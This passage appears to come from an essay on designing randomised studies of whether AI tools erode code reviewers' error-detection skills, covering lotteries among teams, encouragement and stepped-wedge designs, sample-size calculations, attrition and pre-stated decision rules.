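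Reviewers would take the tests before the study and again after three, six and twelve months. After the last round, a random half could work without AI for two weeks and then repeat the error-detection test with new cases. If their scores recover in that time, they had probably got out of the habit of looking carefully or become a little rusty, rather than lost a skill that takes months to rebuild.

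### Separating AI from what comes with it

At a software company, heavy AI users may be senior staff who can choose their own tools or junior staff who need the help. Companies also tend to introduce AI together with training and higher targets.

Assigning access by lottery makes the people with and without the tool similar on average. The lottery should be among teams, because reviewers who sit together share tips and sometimes accounts. Researchers can run separate lotteries for teams with many juniors and teams with few to balance seniority. In the patent trial, about twice as many lawyers got the tool as didn't. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), this split helped with recruitment and with Google's goal of finding users for the product. A two-to-one split needs about an eighth more people than an even one to be equally precise.

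If only the AI group receives training, a lottery doesn't separate the effects of the training from the effects of the AI. Both groups of patent lawyers were offered lessons on the basics of AI, but Park reports that only the AI group also got lessons on the tool and a library of prompts for patent drafting. Some of the senior lawyers' advantage could have come from those lessons and prompts. The company should therefore give every team the same training in code review.

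Workload is harder to deal with. If agents produce more code, reviewers have more to read and less time for each change. Adjusting for this statistically, as one would for seniority, would be a mistake because AI caused the extra workload, so the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect. The company could instead limit how many changes some randomly chosen teams review in a day.

A company that won't withhold AI from anyone can still encourage a random half of its teams to use it, for example with larger usage allowances. Suppose 80% of reviewers in the encouraged teams become heavy users, compared with 30% in the others, and the encouraged teams score 0.1 standard deviations lower. Encouragement raised heavy use by 50 percentage points, so the effect of heavy use on the reviewers who changed their behaviour is −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2 standard deviations. This estimate is valid only if encouragement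 affects scores through AI use alone, so adding a pep talk about careful reviewing would invalidate it.

Wu and colleagues did something close to this when they randomly varied the price of help with logic puzzles. People who bought help went on to place 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who bought none. Selection could explain that difference because people chose whether to buy. Comparing results across prices avoids this problem because the prices were varied at random.

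Gan and Gan propose a longer study in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. An organisation would give an automated checker to its teams in random order until all of them had it, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge design. Researchers would measure everyone's skill beforehand, record how much people practised and how much they relied on the checker, and periodically test them without it. They would compare teams at the same date, because everyone's scores may drift over the year.

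The researchers would also assign extra training by a separate lottery. If teams with the checker get worse, the cause may be lost practice or something else about the checker. If training that replaces the lost practice prevents the decline, lost practice is the likely cause. Gan and Gan point out that the researchers would have to check what people learned from the training, because equal hours don't guarantee equal learning. If people practised less but their skill stayed the same, that would suggest that skill doesn't fade in the way Gan and Gan's model assumes.

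A staggered study runs out of comparison teams once the last wave starts using the tool. If four waves of teams start at the beginning of months 1, 4, 7 and 10, the longest clean comparison is between teams with nine months of use and teams with none, just before the last wave starts.

**AI-free periods.** The company could also schedule weeks without AI, at random times for different teams, to see how well people do their ordinary work unaided. Someone other than the reviewers would have to assign the work, because reviewers may put off difficult changes until they have AI again. These weeks also give people practice, so comparing teams that have one every month with teams that have one every six months would show whether regular practice preserves skill.

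Outages and bans take AI away without researchers having to arrange anything. In one such natural experiment, customer-support agents still worked faster during outages than they had before they got AI. However, Gan and Gan warn that whatever disrupts a system may also make the work harder. A surge in traffic might knock out the company's AI and also flood reviewers with urgent repairs. An outage at the AI provider is better evidence because it has nothing to do with the company's own code. A client's ban on AI is less useful, since clients who ban it may also have more sensitive or complicated programs.

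A long study without a comparison group is hard to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one by Rani and others that followed people over several weeks. Their accuracy on new items just after using AI fell from week to week, but they may simply have become bored, and there was no group without AI to check this against. The same paper describes a study by Strömberg and others that used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores were higher and their closed-book exam scores lower. The records cover a much longer period than any randomised trial so far, but because students were not randomly assigned to use AI, it is harder to rule out other reasons for the change.

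### How many reviewers?

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and d is Cohen's d.

| Effect (d) | People in each group |
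|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.3 | 174 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.78 | 26 |

The losses in the Turkish classrooms and in Liu's repeated fraction experiment were about 0.2 standard deviations. A company with 26 reviewers in each group, the same group size as in Shen and Tamkin's trial, would detect an effect that small only about one time in nine. To be significant, its estimate would have to be at least 0.54, nearly three times the true effect. Significant estimates from small studies therefore tend to be too large.

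Ninety-one patent lawyers completed the final task, 62 with the tool and 29 without. A trial of that size can reliably detect an effect of about 0.63 or larger, ignoring any precision gained by adjusting for the lawyers' backgrounds. Only 24 of the 91 were juniors, and just seven of those worked without the tool, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect among juniors is about 1.26. The trial found no average improvement for juniors, but the tool could still have helped or hurt them substantially. The 0.45 advantage for seniors is also smaller than the 0.73 that a group of 67 could reliably detect.

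Larger trials are possible. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a trial in which 573 consultants tried data-science tasks outside their expertise, some with ChatGPT and training in its use. The researchers found no evidence that those given ChatGPT were better at answering technical questions without it afterwards. If the groups were equal in size, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations.

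The company can work out its own number by adjusting the 392:

- If scores before the study have a correlation of 0.6 with later scores, taking them into account reduces the number to 392 × (1 − 0.6²) = 251.
- Teammates resemble each other, so eight of them provide less information than eight strangers. If 5% of the variation in scores is between teams, a lottery among teams of eight needs 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35 times as many people, or 339.
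- If a third of them drop out, the study has to start with 339 × 1.5, or about 508.

That is just over 1,000 reviewers in total. Few companies have that many, but several could run the same study together, as 11 law firms did in the patent trial.

An encouragement design needs many more people. If encouragement changes AI use for only half of them, the overall effect is half as large, and each group needs four times as many people, or 1,568 instead of 392 before any adjustment. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between AI's effects on juniors and seniors also takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.2.

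When the aim is to compare groups, it is usually better to give many people a short test than a few people a long one, because even a long test measures each person imprecisely. In Gan and Gan's illustration, squared d′ falls by 0.37 in one period, but a 200-case test measures one person's squared d′ with a standard error of about 0.8. Even if everyone lost the same amount, about 73 people would have to take the test twice before researchers could reliably detect the average fall. At six minutes a case, each person would spend 40 hours on the two tests.

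### Problems a lottery doesn't solve

The neuroscientist Sam Gilbert told Nautilus that it would be difficult to find a comparison group who hadn't used chatbots, that it is too soon to measure long-term effects, and that it would be unethical to deny people a technology in a long randomised trial. The ethical objection applies less to a staggered introduction, in which everyone eventually gets the tool. But because almost everyone has already used AI, even a staggered study can't compare users with people who have never used it.

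The best approach is probably to compare two ways of using AI. One group of reviewers would see the AI's verdict on each change immediately, and the other would see it only after recording their own. Both groups would have the same AI, but only the second would have to form a judgment first every time. This comparison can't show the effect of having AI rather than none, but how to use AI is a more useful question for a company that has no intention of giving it up.

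If some teams have to work without AI, a few people will use it secretly. Suppose the true effect is −0.2 and 30% of the comparison group use AI as much as the AI group does. The measured difference shrinks to −0.14, and the study needs about 800 people per group instead of 392. It is better to keep everyone in their assigned group, because the people who break the rule may be the ones who are struggling, and dropping them would reintroduce selection bias. Researchers can then estimate secret use from logs and anonymous questions, and divide the difference in scores by the difference in use, as in the encouragement example.

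AI models will change during the year. The patent lawyers' tool was updated several times, including a switch to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It makes more sense to update the model for all teams on the same day, record the dates, and compare groups within the same month than to freeze one version. With a frozen version, the results would by December apply to a tool that nobody else used. The researchers also need to update the planted errors, since new agents make different mistakes, but they should keep some of the older kinds to compare results over time.

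Some people will drop out. By the final task, 31% of the patent lawyers in the AI group and 33% of the others had done so, although the trial paid them their usual hourly rate for the tests. Vella and Blincoe started with 158 engineers but could match only 95 across their two surveys. Similar dropout rates are reassuring, but the AI group might have lost its weakest members and the other group its busiest. The company can reduce the problem by holding tests during working hours and continuing to test people who change teams. The researchers should also report how the result would change if those who left had scored unusually badly or well.

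People remember questions from repeated tests and discuss them with each other. The researchers could write four sets of cases and give each reviewer a different set each time, in random order, so that an unusually easy set isn't mistaken for an improvement. A few randomly chosen reviewers could take only the final test, to show how much the others had learned from being tested.

Tests of individuals also miss changes in the organisation, as Goody objected to the Vai study. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviewers' reports, rose by only 32%, so each handled 14.1 papers on average instead of 11.6.

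The company should therefore also record results for whole teams, such as how many errors reach customers and how well a team copes when its best reviewer leaves. Riva and colleagues predict that outages will hurt teams more if shared AI tools have replaced their practice or written documentation. Even this study will miss some effects. If AI leads a company to hire fewer juniors, it may run short of experienced reviewers ten years later, and only a comparison of many companies over a long time could show that.

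### Decide beforehand what would count

The patent trial's registration lists what the researchers planned to measure and allows for up to 350 participants, but it doesn't state the smallest effect the trial was designed to detect. A company should state this for its own study before it sees any results, because otherwise almost any small difference can be presented as alarming or trivial.

Suppose it decides that a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations in error detection is too small to matter. After a year, it would compare the 95% interval for the difference with these rules:

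| Interval for error detection | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely below zero | Erosion |
| Entirely above zero | Strengthening |
| Includes zero and lies between −0.2 and +0.2 | Neither |
| Includes zero but extends beyond −0.2 or +0.2 | Undecided |

Establishing "neither" takes more people than detecting an effect. If AI truly makes no difference, a study with 392 people per group has only a 60% chance of producing an interval narrow enough to establish that. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 525 people per group.

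The other tests show whether the erosion or strengthening is limited to one skill or extends to reasoning in general. If reviewers get worse at finding errors but show no meaningful difference on the reports about medicine and public spending, they have lost a particular skill, as the practice account predicts. A claim that AI weakens reasoning in general requires a loss on those reports as well. The same applies to gains.

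Either deskilling or never-skilling could produce a loss, and the scores from before the study would help tell them apart. A loss counts as either one only if it persists when reviewers know that errors are present, are paid to find them and have had their two weeks without AI. If AI users do worse at tracing code but better at describing tasks, the company should report both results.
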